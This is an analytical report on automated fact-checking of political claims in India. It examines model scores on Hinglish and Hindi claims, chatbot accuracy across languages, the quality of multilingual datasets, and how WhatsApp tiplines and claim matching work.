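Real political claims usually contain far fewer clues to their verdicts than FEVER's claims do. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) tested models on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that uses six labels. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested newer language models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, first with only the speaker's name and then with summaries of fact-checks. Usmanova and colleagues used AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims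 with four labels. The table compares the macro-F1 scores from these tests with those on HiFACT, assuming that the models tested on HiFACT received only the claims.

| Claims and model | Labels | Claim alone | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, BERT | 6 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PolitiFact, language models without web search | 6 | 0.1–0.3 | up to 0.90 |
| AVeriTeC, best model in each condition | 4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
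| HiFACT, CM-BERT | 4 | 0.71 | – |
| HiFACT, HiFACTMix | 4 | 0.82 | – |

The datasets and labels differ, so small differences mean little, but 0.82 is far above every other score for claims alone. Uneven labels cannot explain it, because always choosing the same one of four labels would give a macro-F1 of at most 0.25. CM-BERT's score is almost as surprising. Thakur and colleagues describe it as a test of how well a model trained on code-mixed text interprets political statements, and do not mention giving it evidence. If it had none, the wording of HiFACT's claims reveals a lot about their labels. Clues might include traces of translation, repeated claims or the habits of particular chief ministers.

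The methods section may instead be incomplete, and parts of the paper suggest that the classifier did receive evidence. Thakur and colleagues call pairs of claims and evidence the basic unit for classification. In their error analysis, they attribute some wrong labels to unrelated evidence that shared many words with the claim. They also say the search raised accuracy by 5.8%, which would be impossible if it ran after the verdict. But they show no result for the system without the search, so a reader cannot tell where the 5.8% comes from.

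If the classifier did receive evidence, its score would still overstate how well it would handle new claims. Annotators had already found a passage for each claim by hand, which no one will have done for a new claim, and the system only had to pick it out of a store of about 1,500. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, two language models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with hand-picked evidence than with evidence the software found. Bad evidence can be worse than none. On social media posts about climate change, the same models were 19 to 24 points less accurate with retrieved documents than with the claim alone.

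The same caution applies to the scores of 0.90 on PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues stored a summary of the matching fact-check for every claim, including PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the answer and copy it. This helps when a false claim is repeated, but not when a claim is new and has no fact-check yet.

Hansen and colleagues' best model on PolitiFact received only the search results for each claim, not the claim itself. Its macro-F1 was 0.36, higher than when a model received both, so the search results alone gave some indication of whether the claim was true. A system can therefore predict a label from the evidence without comparing it with the claim, and would do so more easily if annotators had written the evidence after choosing the label.

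The direct test of whether a model relies on evidence is to keep the claim fixed, swap the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies this test to models trained on FEVER. In one training run, models that could use the claim's text were about 84% accurate but tended to keep the original verdict after the swap. In another run, such a model was 99% accurate and followed the new evidence 97% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a model follows the evidence. Testing HiFACTMix this way would require 300 claims and some rewritten evidence.

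Political campaigners could exploit a system that relies on wording. They could phrase a false claim the way true claims in the training data are phrased, without making it more plausible. Xiao and Mayer describe one study of news articles in which detection by writing style was over 80% accurate on ordinary texts and about 50% accurate on texts written to evade it.

### Explanations that follow the verdict

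FLAN-T5 generates an explanation after the classifier has chosen a label. The sample prompt begins "Explain why the claim is false", followed by the claim and the evidence. Presumably the system replaces "false" with whichever label the classifier chose, since otherwise it would generate arguments against true claims too, but the paper does not confirm this. Even with that change, FLAN-T5 would have to justify the label whether or not the evidence supports it. It would be safer to prompt it to explain what the evidence shows, and to flag any conflict with the label for human review.

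The explanations scored 0.64 on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and 0.51 on BLEU, which counts shared short phrases. Thakur and colleagues describe the comparison text as the evidence in one part of the paper and as a reference explanation written by a person in another. If they used the evidence, a system could score well by copying it.

Neither measure detects a reversal of meaning. "The state has suspended the scheme in one district" contradicts "The state has not suspended the scheme in one district", but all nine words of the first appear in order in the ten-word second. Precision is therefore 0.9, recall is 1, and the usual F1 version of ROUGE-L is about 0.95. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-L does not directly measure factual correctness, but the web page still shows it to users as a sign of quality.

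Human judgement is better evidence. Three language experts rated 150 explanations and judged 89% of them clear, logical and consistent with the retrieved evidence, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Thakur and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed. More importantly, an explanation can be consistent with evidence that has nothing to do with the claim. If the system retrieved an order from the wrong state for the lunch message, a clear and accurate summary of that order would still meet these criteria. The 89% figure therefore does not measure how many users would get a correct explanation. Bad explanations may also do harm. DeVerna and colleagues cite an experiment in which inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks left people worse at judging headlines.

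### Political neutrality

Thakur and colleagues write that they took every step to keep the annotation politically neutral. They do not report how many annotators they used, how they chose the claims or how accurate the system is for each party.

The dataset includes only chief ministers' claims, so it leaves out the prime minister and opposition leaders who don't run a state. In August 2025 the BJP and its allies governed well over half of the 28 states, so a sample spread evenly across states would consist mostly of their claims. Chief ministers also mostly praise their own governments. The lunch message accuses someone in power of stopping free school lunches, which makes it unlike most of the claims the classifier was trained on.

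A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between parties. If 200 of the 300 test claims came from one alliance, and the system got 88% of those right but only 77% of the other 100, its overall accuracy would be 84.3%. Its error rate for the second group would be 23%, almost twice the 12% for the first. The kind of error also matters, because calling a politician's true statement false does damage that calling a false statement true does not.

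Publishing the results by party would help, but 300 claims are too few for detailed comparisons. With about 11 test claims for each chief minister, the margin of error for any one minister would be over 20 percentage points. A proper test of party bias would need more claims, matched so that only the party differs.

### What would happen with 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform ran the system on 100,000 political posts, 5% of them false. Thakur and colleagues do not give separate success rates for true and false claims, and accuracy on four labels does not translate directly into accuracy at telling true from false. As a rough guide, assume the system correctly classifies 84.3% of false posts and 84.3% of true ones.

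The program would flag 4,215 of the 5,000 false posts and miss 785. It would also wrongly flag 15.7% of the 95,000 true posts, or 14,915. Only 22% of its 19,130 flags would be correct. It would make 15,700 mistakes in all, over three times as many as a program that called every post true.

More generally, if *b* is the base rate and *s* is the success rate on both kinds of post, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

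| Share of posts that are false | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 843 | 15,543 | 5% |
| 5% | 4,215 | 14,915 | 22% |
| 20% | 16,860 | 12,560 | 57% |
| 50% | 42,150 | 7,850 | 84% |

The top row may be the most realistic for politicians' own posts. Wirtschafter, Batista and colleagues (2024) found that less than 1% of political leaders' social media posts contained misinformation, though there was little overlap in what the detection methods they compared found. The 20% row is close to the share of false messages among viral WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh. Xiao and Mayer cite a study in which the apparent share of misinformation in American election news ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which list of unreliable websites the researchers used. A platform may therefore not know which row applies to it.

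Automatic labelling would be indefensible if only 5% of posts were false. Among 100,000 posts, the system would label nearly 15,000 true ones as false, and if these errors fell more heavily on one party, that party would have good reason to call the system partisan. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 84.3% of false posts, the system could wrongly flag only about 470 of the 95,000 true posts. It would have to classify roughly 99.5% of true posts correctly, and a test of 300 claims is far too small to show that.

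The same flags are of some use to human fact-checkers. Someone who read 19,130 posts at random would find about 957 false ones, compared with 4,215 among the flagged posts. But at a minute each, reading all the flagged posts would take one person 40 eight-hour days, so a newsroom would have to rank them and read only the top few hundred. It could rank them by the classifier's probabilities if posts given a 95% chance of being false were false about 95% of the time, but Thakur and colleagues do not report whether they are. If the probabilities reflect wording, the posts that sound most like earlier falsehoods will rank at the top, and new kinds of falsehood will rank near the bottom.

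The evidence search may be more useful to a newsroom than the verdict. A journalist who pastes in a Hinglish claim and gets ten passages from official documents and earlier fact-checks can dismiss the irrelevant ones in seconds. The newsroom needs to know how often the right passage is among those ten. *IndicClaimBuster* (Pal, Jana and Das, 2025) has since introduced a dataset with code-mixed claims on which researchers could try the search.

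## How language models perform on claims in Indian languages

HiFACTMix had to be trained on labelled Hinglish claims, but general-purpose chatbots can read and answer in many Indian languages without such training. People already use them this way. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that most requests to the chatbot Grok on X in spring 2025 were in languages other than English.

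A chatbot could get the message about free school lunches wrong in three ways. It could misread the text, for example by taking *band* to mean a group of musicians. It could lack background knowledge, such as the name of the official meal scheme. Or its web search could return the wrong source, such as an order from another state. Each problem needs a different remedy. When researchers tested chatbots on Hindi news in February 2026, most errors came from the search.

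### Same-day news in six languages

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search switched on. Over 14 days, they collected each day's articles from the BBC's English (US and Canada), French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Local journalists write the articles, so the Hindi ones are not translations. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the articles into 25 questions per language per day, or 2,100 in total, each with five possible answers. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the city of Kanpur. All six chatbots answered the same questions on the same day.

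Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in each of the other languages.

| Chatbot | Hindi | Average of the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 96.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5 | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 71.9% |

Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi. With 350 Hindi questions, each chatbot's Hindi score has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Average scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English score, so the low Hindi scores don't reflect a general weakness outside English.

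Suzgun and colleagues point out that weaker chatbots tend to lose more points in Hindi. But error rates rise proportionally more for stronger ones. Grok 4 was wrong 14% of the time in Hindi and 3% elsewhere, about 4.5 times as often, while GPT-4o mini was wrong only 1.6 times as often. Someone who trusts Grok's English answers could therefore badly overestimate the accuracy of its Hindi ones.

Political messages on WhatsApp are probably harder for the models than the BBC questions. Unlike the lunch message, those questions were in standard Hindi and gave the date. The test included no other Indian language. The companies have released newer models since February, which may do better.

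### Why the Hindi answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from all six languages by cause. In 39% of cases, the search had found nothing relevant. In another 33%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on the cause in just 55% of cases.

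One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article it came from put the figure at 7%, but English-language maritime sources put it at 10% to 12%. GPT-5 understood the question and correctly reported a different source, answering 10%. The question didn't mention the BBC, so it is debatable whether that answer is wrong. A fact-checker would have the same problem with a viral message that gave either figure.

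Suzgun and colleagues argue that this happens often in Hindi because the search tools favour English pages. When chatbots answered in Hindi, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations, more than any Hindi news outlet. Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi site, received 2.2%. But about 90% of citations went to sites outside the top four, so the ranking only weakly supports their argument and shows little about the overall balance between English and Hindi. The two Gemini models also cited redirect links that hid the original site.

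GPT-5's lower accuracy on Hindi questions seems to arise because web search helps it less in Hindi than in English. Without search, it got about 60% of the Hindi questions and about 58% of the English ones right. With search, it got 75% and 89% right, a gain of about 15 points in Hindi and 31 in English. The two sets of questions were different, so the comparison is not exact, but if GPT-5 had trouble reading Hindi, its Hindi score without search should have been lower too.

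Sources with different details account for a little under half of the 10.6-point gap between Hindi and the other languages, as roughly estimated from the published figures. The chatbots made about 434 errors in Hindi, and 38.5% of those, or 167, were of this kind. That is 8% of all Hindi answers, compared with 3% of answers in the other languages. The category also includes sources about the wrong period or group of people, so English pages that displaced Hindi ones explain a smaller share of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from searches that found nothing useful, because the Hindi failures often concerned village-level incidents or local administration.

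Two features of the test may have widened the gap. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in Lucknow might see more Hindi pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots got wrong more often in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

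The BBC's pages are prominent on the web, which should make them easy to find, but the BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying them. GPT-5 and Claude almost never cited the BBC. Grok cited it between 7.9 and 9.2 times a day in the other five languages, but only 2.1 times a day in Hindi. Grok's unusually large drop in performance in Hindi may be partly due to losing access to the articles the questions were based on.

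### Open answers and false premises

Real users don't give chatbots five answers to choose from. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots the same questions with and without answer options. Average accuracy across all languages fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them, and individual chatbots lost between 11 and 22 points. Hindi accuracy would be around 63% if it fell by the average 16 points, but the test had only 25 questions per language, too few to measure the Hindi loss reliably.

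People who ask about a rumour also often assume it is true. "Why did the chief minister stop free school lunches?" contains a claim that a chatbot should check before answering. To test whether chatbots do this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real events. For example, after the American civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died, they asked for the birth name of the late "Jesse Jackson Jr.", his living son. Each chatbot answered 100 such questions, each with an option to reject the premise or say there was too little information.

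The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false premise, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude detected 78% of the false premises but often still chose a wrong answer. Grok detected 59% but did better overall because its search often found the correct facts. For a user checking a rumour, a chatbot that detects the false premise may be more useful even if its final answer is wrong, because the user at least learns that there is a problem.

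All these altered questions were in English, and the researchers designed them to mislead, so the scores do not estimate everyday accuracy. Scores could well be lower in Hindi, because a chatbot that relies on search to correct a false premise would get poorer search results.

### Datasets of claims and evidence

Suzgun and colleagues tested answers to questions about the news. To test verdicts on claims instead, researchers need claims with evidence and labels, which are scarce in Indian languages. Of the datasets in this report that include Hinglish, the largest is IndicClaimBuster, from Pal and colleagues. It has 9,153 claims in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish about politics, health, and law and order, each labelled "supports" or "refutes". The English, Hindi and Bengali claims began as news headlines, and the Hinglish ones as tweets.

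For each claim, two language models each wrote a passage of evidence and a person collected a third. Annotators picked the best passage and chose the claim's label. Pal and colleagues trained several small language models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best verdict scores, first with the annotators' chosen passage and then with the three passages that a search program ranked highest.

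| Language | Claims | Best passage among top five results | Macro-F1, chosen passage | Macro-F1, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,959 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 1,393 | 78% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Bengali | 2,853 | 59% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hinglish | 1,948 | 24% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The search column counts only one of the three passages about each claim, so it understates how often the program found something useful. Even allowing for this, the Hinglish score is much lower. Pal and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture of languages, but the type of text also differs. Headlines report events in the vocabulary of news articles, while one of the Hinglish tweets is a question about whether Christianity teaches people to cheat. A fair comparison would need Hindi tweets or Hinglish headlines.

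The high verdict scores deserve more suspicion. Headlines from reputable outlets are mostly true, so the annotators found only 361 refuted claims. Pal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write another 4,396, or 92% of the false claims, by changing names, dates and other details in the true ones. In one claim, the model changed the start of a parliamentary session from 25 April to 30 April. Such edits test whether a system notices small discrepancies, but they don't much resemble misinformation such as an old burial photograph with a new caption.

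Some of the edited claims may not be false at all. The model changed a headline about a Muslim constable who wanted to hang Kasab, a gunman in the 2008 Mumbai attacks, into one about a Hindu officer who urged strict action against him. Evidence about the constable doesn't refute the new headline, so the right label would be "not enough information", which the dataset lacks. The edits can also leave clues in the wording. In Pal and colleagues' Hinglish example, the model added capital letters and tidied the spelling. A classifier could learn to label neat Hinglish as false, which would be no help on WhatsApp and might make it less accurate there.

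A smaller dataset by the same group has the opposite flaw. In *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking*, Pal, Jana and colleagues mostly left the true headlines unchanged and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the evidence to contradict them, so true claims are labelled "refutes". In one case, the Supreme Court had suspended an order to remove a police chief, but GPT-4o mini changed the evidence to say it had not. Training on such examples can teach a model to compare two texts, but not to recognise actual falsehoods.

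That dataset has about 2,800 pairs of claims and evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 967 of them entirely, and the team used these only for training. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Hindi, 0.86 in Bengali and 0.78 in Hinglish. MuRIL, the model behind HiFACTMix, scored only 0.37 in Hinglish, but 0.84 on IndicClaimBuster with the chosen evidence. The smaller dataset had just 159 Hinglish pairs for training, so the low score is probably due more to a lack of training data than to a basic inability to process Hinglish.

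Bansal, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Fragments to Facts*, collected 5,000 false and 5,000 true Hindi stories from fact-checking websites, along with the journalists' explanations. They then asked three language models to explain a verdict from the opening paragraph alone. In a sample of 1,500 explanations, the models often focused on unusual words or a single aspect of the story, whereas the journalists had weighed several facts. The prompt was deliberately simple, so these results don't show the best the models could do.

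### Claims in Telugu, with good and bad evidence

Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, tested the effect of evidence more directly. They collected 5,006 English claims, mostly from an existing Indian dataset and fact-checking websites. About half were false. Google Translate produced Telugu versions, which three native speakers corrected. Language models labeled each claim true or false under three conditions: with no documents, with documents from a basic automatic search, and with text from web pages that the annotators had selected.

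| Model | Language | Claim alone (F1) | Automatic search (F1) | Selected pages (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | English | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | Telugu | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Telugu | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Telugu | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Good documents nearly closed the performance gap between the languages for all three models, even though the documents were in English and the claims in Telugu. Bad documents were worse than none. Llama 3.3's score fell from 0.71 to 0.39 in Telugu, below the 0.5 or so that random guessing would give on these claims.

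The scores with selected pages probably overstate how well the models would do on new rumours. Nearly all the false claims came from fact-checking sites, so some of the selected pages may state the verdict. The models are also old, and translated Telugu may be easier for a model than what Telugu speakers write. But Suzgun and colleagues found the same pattern in much stronger chatbots, which nearly always answered correctly once they had the right source.

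### Knowledge of India without a search

A chatbot also needs background knowledge, if only to know what to search for. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with 3,471 short questions on subjects such as Indian history, law, politics and sport. A language model wrote the questions from textbooks and exam guides, and three people reviewed them. The reviewers rejected 20% to 25% of the questions that had already passed automatic checks, which suggests that datasets of unreviewed machine-written claims may contain many flaws.

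In English, without web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87% of the questions correctly, but it had also written them, which gave it an advantage. Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, scored 62%. Sarvam 30B, which its developers trained specifically on Indian languages, scored 49%. Law was among the weakest subjects, and six models averaged about 46% on it. This matters for checking political claims, which often depend on what a law or government order says.

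Jain and colleagues translated the questions into 19 Indian languages but report results for only nine of those languages and two models. Gemma 4 did better in Hindi (67%) than in English, and slightly worse in Marathi (61%) and Gujarati (58%). Sarvam, which was trained on Indian languages, did much worse in Hindi (39%) than in English. Training on Indian languages therefore doesn't guarantee better knowledge of India, although the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

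Gemma's scores in the other six languages are harder to trust. Its 70.1% on the 153 commerce questions in Assamese would mean 107.25 correct answers. Averaging over several runs might explain such fractions, but the paper doesn't mention any averaging. Gemma's scores in Assamese, Telugu and Odia also rise and fall almost exactly together from subject to subject.

Ideally, a model should decline to judge claims it can't assess reliably. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested older models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Assamese. GPT-4o was 73% accurate but declined to judge 43% of the claims. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was 63% accurate and declined 10%. If these accuracy figures exclude refusals, GPT-4o gave wrong verdicts on about 15% of all claims and Llama on about 33%, but Llama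 also gave more correct verdicts, 56% against 42%. GPT-4o would suit a newsroom with staff to check the claims it declines, but a member of the public who gets no answer may believe the rumour.

Saju and colleagues also found significant gaps in performance between languages. These gaps are unfair to users, because a Hindi speaker and an English speaker who rely on the same chatbot run different risks of being misled. They can also be unfair to the people the claims are about. If only the local Hindi press has reported a village council's decision, a chatbot that searches mainly in English is more likely to misjudge a true statement about it.

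### Translation and other remedies

One common remedy is to translate the claim into English and check the translation. Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) argued for English in *Better To Ask in English?* after testing four models on 200 questions about India. The smaller models answered more accurately in English than in any of the 19 Indian languages, but GPT-4o, the strongest, scored slightly higher in Hindi (4.32 out of 5) than in English (4.24). Gemma 4's results in 2026 are similar, so translation may now reduce a good model's accuracy on Hindi claims, though Sarvam might still benefit from it.

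Translating claims into English helps most when a model misreads the original language. Llama 3 scored 0.43 on Telugu claims and 0.80 on the same claims in English, but translation would gain less than that difference, because the English claims were the originals and a translated claim would contain new errors. When Chikkala and colleagues used Google to translate their English text into Telugu and back, the result scored 0.255 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures phrases shared with the original. Some of the differences were harmless rewording, but native speakers had to make 31,465 corrections to the Telugu.

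Names and official terms are a particular risk. One claim said that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had opened bridges built by "BRO", the Border Roads Organisation. A model's response treated the acronym as "brother" and stated that the minister himself, not his brother, had opened the bridges. Jain and colleagues found that two Google translation services handled legal and political terms inconsistently, and switched to another model. A checking system could reduce such errors by leaving acronyms and names untranslated. It could also show users its reading of the claim before giving a verdict, so that they could spot mistranslations.

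If a model lacks the information needed to check a claim, translating the claim into English helps only if the model has more of that information in English. Supplying relevant documents works better, as the Telugu results show, and the documents don't have to be in the same language as the claim. A larger model may also help. When neither documents nor a larger model is available, the system should decline to give a verdict.

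Translation can make the search problem worse. An English query about a village in Bihar will mostly find English pages, which may describe a different incident or none at all. Suzgun and colleagues recommend better indexing of pages in Devanagari, higher rankings for local-language sources and better matching of names across scripts. These changes are largely up to the search companies, but a newsroom could run each search in both the original language and English and keep only results that match the claim's place and date. If the two searches give different figures, as they did for Indian sailors, the system should show both with their sources and leave the verdict to a journalist.

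## WhatsApp tiplines, claim matching and deepfake analysis

A newsroom can use software to receive questions, sort them and send out answers, even if journalists decide every verdict. Many Indian fact-checkers do this through a WhatsApp tipline, an account to which anyone can forward a suspicious message. Tiplines also show fact-checkers some of what circulates in private groups.

### From forwarded message to reply

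Suppose someone forwards the message about free school lunches. The software records it and compares it with earlier messages and published fact-checks. If it finds a very close match, it can send back the existing fact-check immediately, without human review. If the match is less certain, a fact-checker confirms or rejects it.

A message with no match joins a queue, where the software groups different versions of the same claim so staff can see how many people have asked about it. A journalist decides whether the claim is checkable and worth the time, does the research, chooses a verdict and writes the fact-check. The software then sends it to the people who asked.

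*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale) analyses 580 text messages in English, Hindi and Telugu from March to May 2021, taken from tiplines run by members of Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations. About 66% of the messages got no verdict, only a label such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" or "please send more". Some people asked for the capital of India or wanted to join a news group. One person wrote in Hinglish that the matter was serious and begged someone to talk to them. Of the 196 messages that did get a verdict, 105 were false, 33 partly false and 58 true, so people also use tiplines to check true messages.

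A new claim took an average of 2.92 days from first submission to published fact-check, and fact-checkers finished about 94% within four days. The averages by language were 2.15 days for English, 2.98 for Hindi and 3.2 for Telugu. These would give an overall average of about 2.6 days, not 2.92, so the exact figure is uncertain. The study leaves out images, audio and video, which may take longer.

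Shahi and Hale found no user whose messages had been checked by more than one organisation, and infer that each tipline has its own audience. However, their data include only messages that a fact-checker had dealt with, so someone who wrote to two tiplines and heard back from one would look like a user of only that one. If the audiences are separate, a fact-check sent by one newsroom won't reach people who use another's tipline unless the newsrooms share their work.

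### The 2019 election tipline

Proto, an Indian media training start-up, ran a tipline called Checkpoint during the 2019 general election. It used Check, open-source software from the non-profit Meedan, and WhatsApp gave technical help. Vice reported that replies would tell users whether a rumour was true, false, misleading or disputed. But BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp's New Tip Line Is Apparently "Not A Helpline" For Fake News* reported that Proto's website described the tipline as "not a helpline" and said its main purpose was to gather data for research. Proto had said that replies could take up to 24 hours, but Poynter reported that a Wall Street Journal journalist had waited more than 30.

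WhatsApp told Gadgets360 that answering every user was difficult and that it had been open about the research purpose from the beginning. Its announcement did call Checkpoint a research project, but that was little help to voters who wanted a rumour checked before polling day.

The tipline worked much better as a source of data. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, by Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), covers the 157,995 messages the tipline received from March to June 2019, including 37,823 different texts and 34,655 different images. The researchers grouped similar texts, and a journalist examined the 559 groups with at least five different versions. Of these, 257 contained a checkable claim. Hindi accounted for 47% of the texts in those groups, English for 35% and Malayalam for 6%, with about 2% each for Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Proto advertised mostly in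 Hindi and English, so these shares don't show how much misinformation there is in each language.

The most common election rumour advised people missing from the voter list to demand a "challenge vote" at the polling station. The tipline received it 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

The researchers then compared the tipline with the public political groups that Garimella and Eckles had monitored over the same months. Among items shared more than 100 times in those groups, 67% of images and 23% of texts had also reached the tipline. Published Indian fact-checks matched only about 10% of the popular texts. About three-quarters of the tipline's image clusters had no match in the public groups, presumably because many of these images circulated in private chats.

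About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images in the public groups appeared on the tipline first. Across all images, though, only 39% of shares in the public groups came after someone had submitted the image to the tipline, and for texts the figure was 32%. Even instant fact-checks could have influenced at most those later shares. On average, half of all submissions of a claim arrived within five hours. If a new claim takes about three days to check, as it did in 2021, most people who ask about it will have done so long before an answer is available.

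The data did not include the fact-checks, so the study cannot show whether replies changed what anyone believed or forwarded. Several of the researchers worked with Meedan, whose software ran the tipline, but they state that they alone chose the questions and methods. The tipline's reach was small, at about one message for every 2,500 of India's 400 million WhatsApp users.

### How software matches claims

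Newsrooms don't have time to fact-check every version of a rumour separately. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) defines two messages as a match if a single fact-check can answer both, and presents an embedding model for finding such pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil.

They began with a good English model, the "teacher", and a multilingual model, the "student". The training data were English sentences with their translations. For a sentence *s* and its translation *t*, training adjusts the student *S* to reduce

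(*T*(*s*) − *S*(*s*))² + (*T*(*s*) − *S*(*t*))²,

where *T*(*s*) is the teacher's embedding. Both terms shrink as the student's embeddings of the two sentences approach the teacher's embedding of the English one. A Tamil sentence and its English translation should therefore end up close together, though the teacher knows no Tamil.

Two messages match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Native speakers labelled 2,343 pairs of messages, and the researchers looked for the threshold with the highest F1 in each language.

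| Language | Labelled pairs | Pairs that match | Best threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 398 | 15% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 399 | 21% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Malayalam | 604 | 7% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Bengali | 644 | 6% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Tamil | 298 | 11% | 0.96 | 0.57 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the Tamil one is based on only about 33 matching pairs. But the best threshold differs between languages, which is a practical problem. With a common threshold of 0.90, the software would miss many English matches and accept many wrong ones in Tamil. The version that newsrooms used grouped messages automatically above 0.95 and left less similar pairs for a person to confirm. That cutoff is cautious in English and Hindi but slightly below the best threshold in Bengali and Tamil, so human review gave the least protection in the languages where the model was weakest.

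Grouping can also put dissimilar messages together. For the 2019 data, each new message joined a group if it was similar enough to any one member. If messages A and C each have a similarity of *c* to message B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2*c*² − 1. With a threshold of 0.90, that is 0.62, and messages linked through a longer chain can be even less similar. In practice this rarely happened. The journalist looked at three messages from each of the 559 large groups, including the most and least typical, and found that they belonged together in 98% of the groups. In 137 groups the three messages were in more than one language, and the journalist could identify the same claim across languages in 132 of those.

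Kazemi and colleagues also examined 89 errors the software made with a simple threshold. It missed a match in 65 cases and wrongly matched messages in the other 24. Of those 24 pairs, 16 shared some claims but not others. Long WhatsApp forwards often contain several claims, so a fact-check may address only one and leave the reader thinking it has addressed them all.

### A correct fact-check for the wrong claim

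A match can return the wrong verdict even when the wording is identical. Suppose the lunch message circulates in one state in March, and a fact-checker finds that school lunches there are continuing as normal and publishes a verdict of "false". In August the chief minister of another state does stop school lunches, and people there forward the same sentence.

The two messages are the same text, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. The tipline replies within seconds that the claim is false and links to the March article. That article is accurate, but it is about another chief minister. A trusted newsroom has therefore told a parent whose child just lost a free meal that this hasn't happened, and has wrongly cleared the chief minister responsible.

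Raising the threshold would not help, so the newsroom would have to store the place and date with each fact-check and have the software prompt the user with "Which state is this about?" before it replies. The newsroom could also have a journalist recheck fact-checks about government schemes after a few weeks. Each safeguard would take away some of the speed that makes automatic replies attractive.

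Names cause similar problems. The data that Kazemi and colleagues collected include two warnings with almost the same wording, one about a fake picture of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the other about a fake picture of the cricketer Virat Kohli. Annotators labelled the pair "very dissimilar" because a fact-check of one picture is no use for the other. Software could compare names separately and reject matches between messages about different people.

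### Finding fact-checks across languages

A Hindi-speaking user may need a fact-check that exists only in English. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to find the right fact-check for a social media post. Each system returned ten results and succeeded if at least one was relevant. The best system succeeded for 96.0% of posts when the post and the fact-check had to be in the same language. When they could be in different languages, the best score was 85.9%, with about 272,000 fact-checks to search.

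Hindi posts with English fact-checks made up 2,337 of the 5,322 pairs in the cross-language test, so a system that failed badly on Hindi could hardly have scored that well. But Peng and colleagues give no separate Hindi score. The same-language test included no Indian languages, and the cross-language test had no posts in Tamil, Telugu or Marathi. One strong team translated everything into English and another used the original languages, with almost equal results (81.0% and 82.5% in the cross-language test), so newsrooms can choose whichever approach is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes with names.

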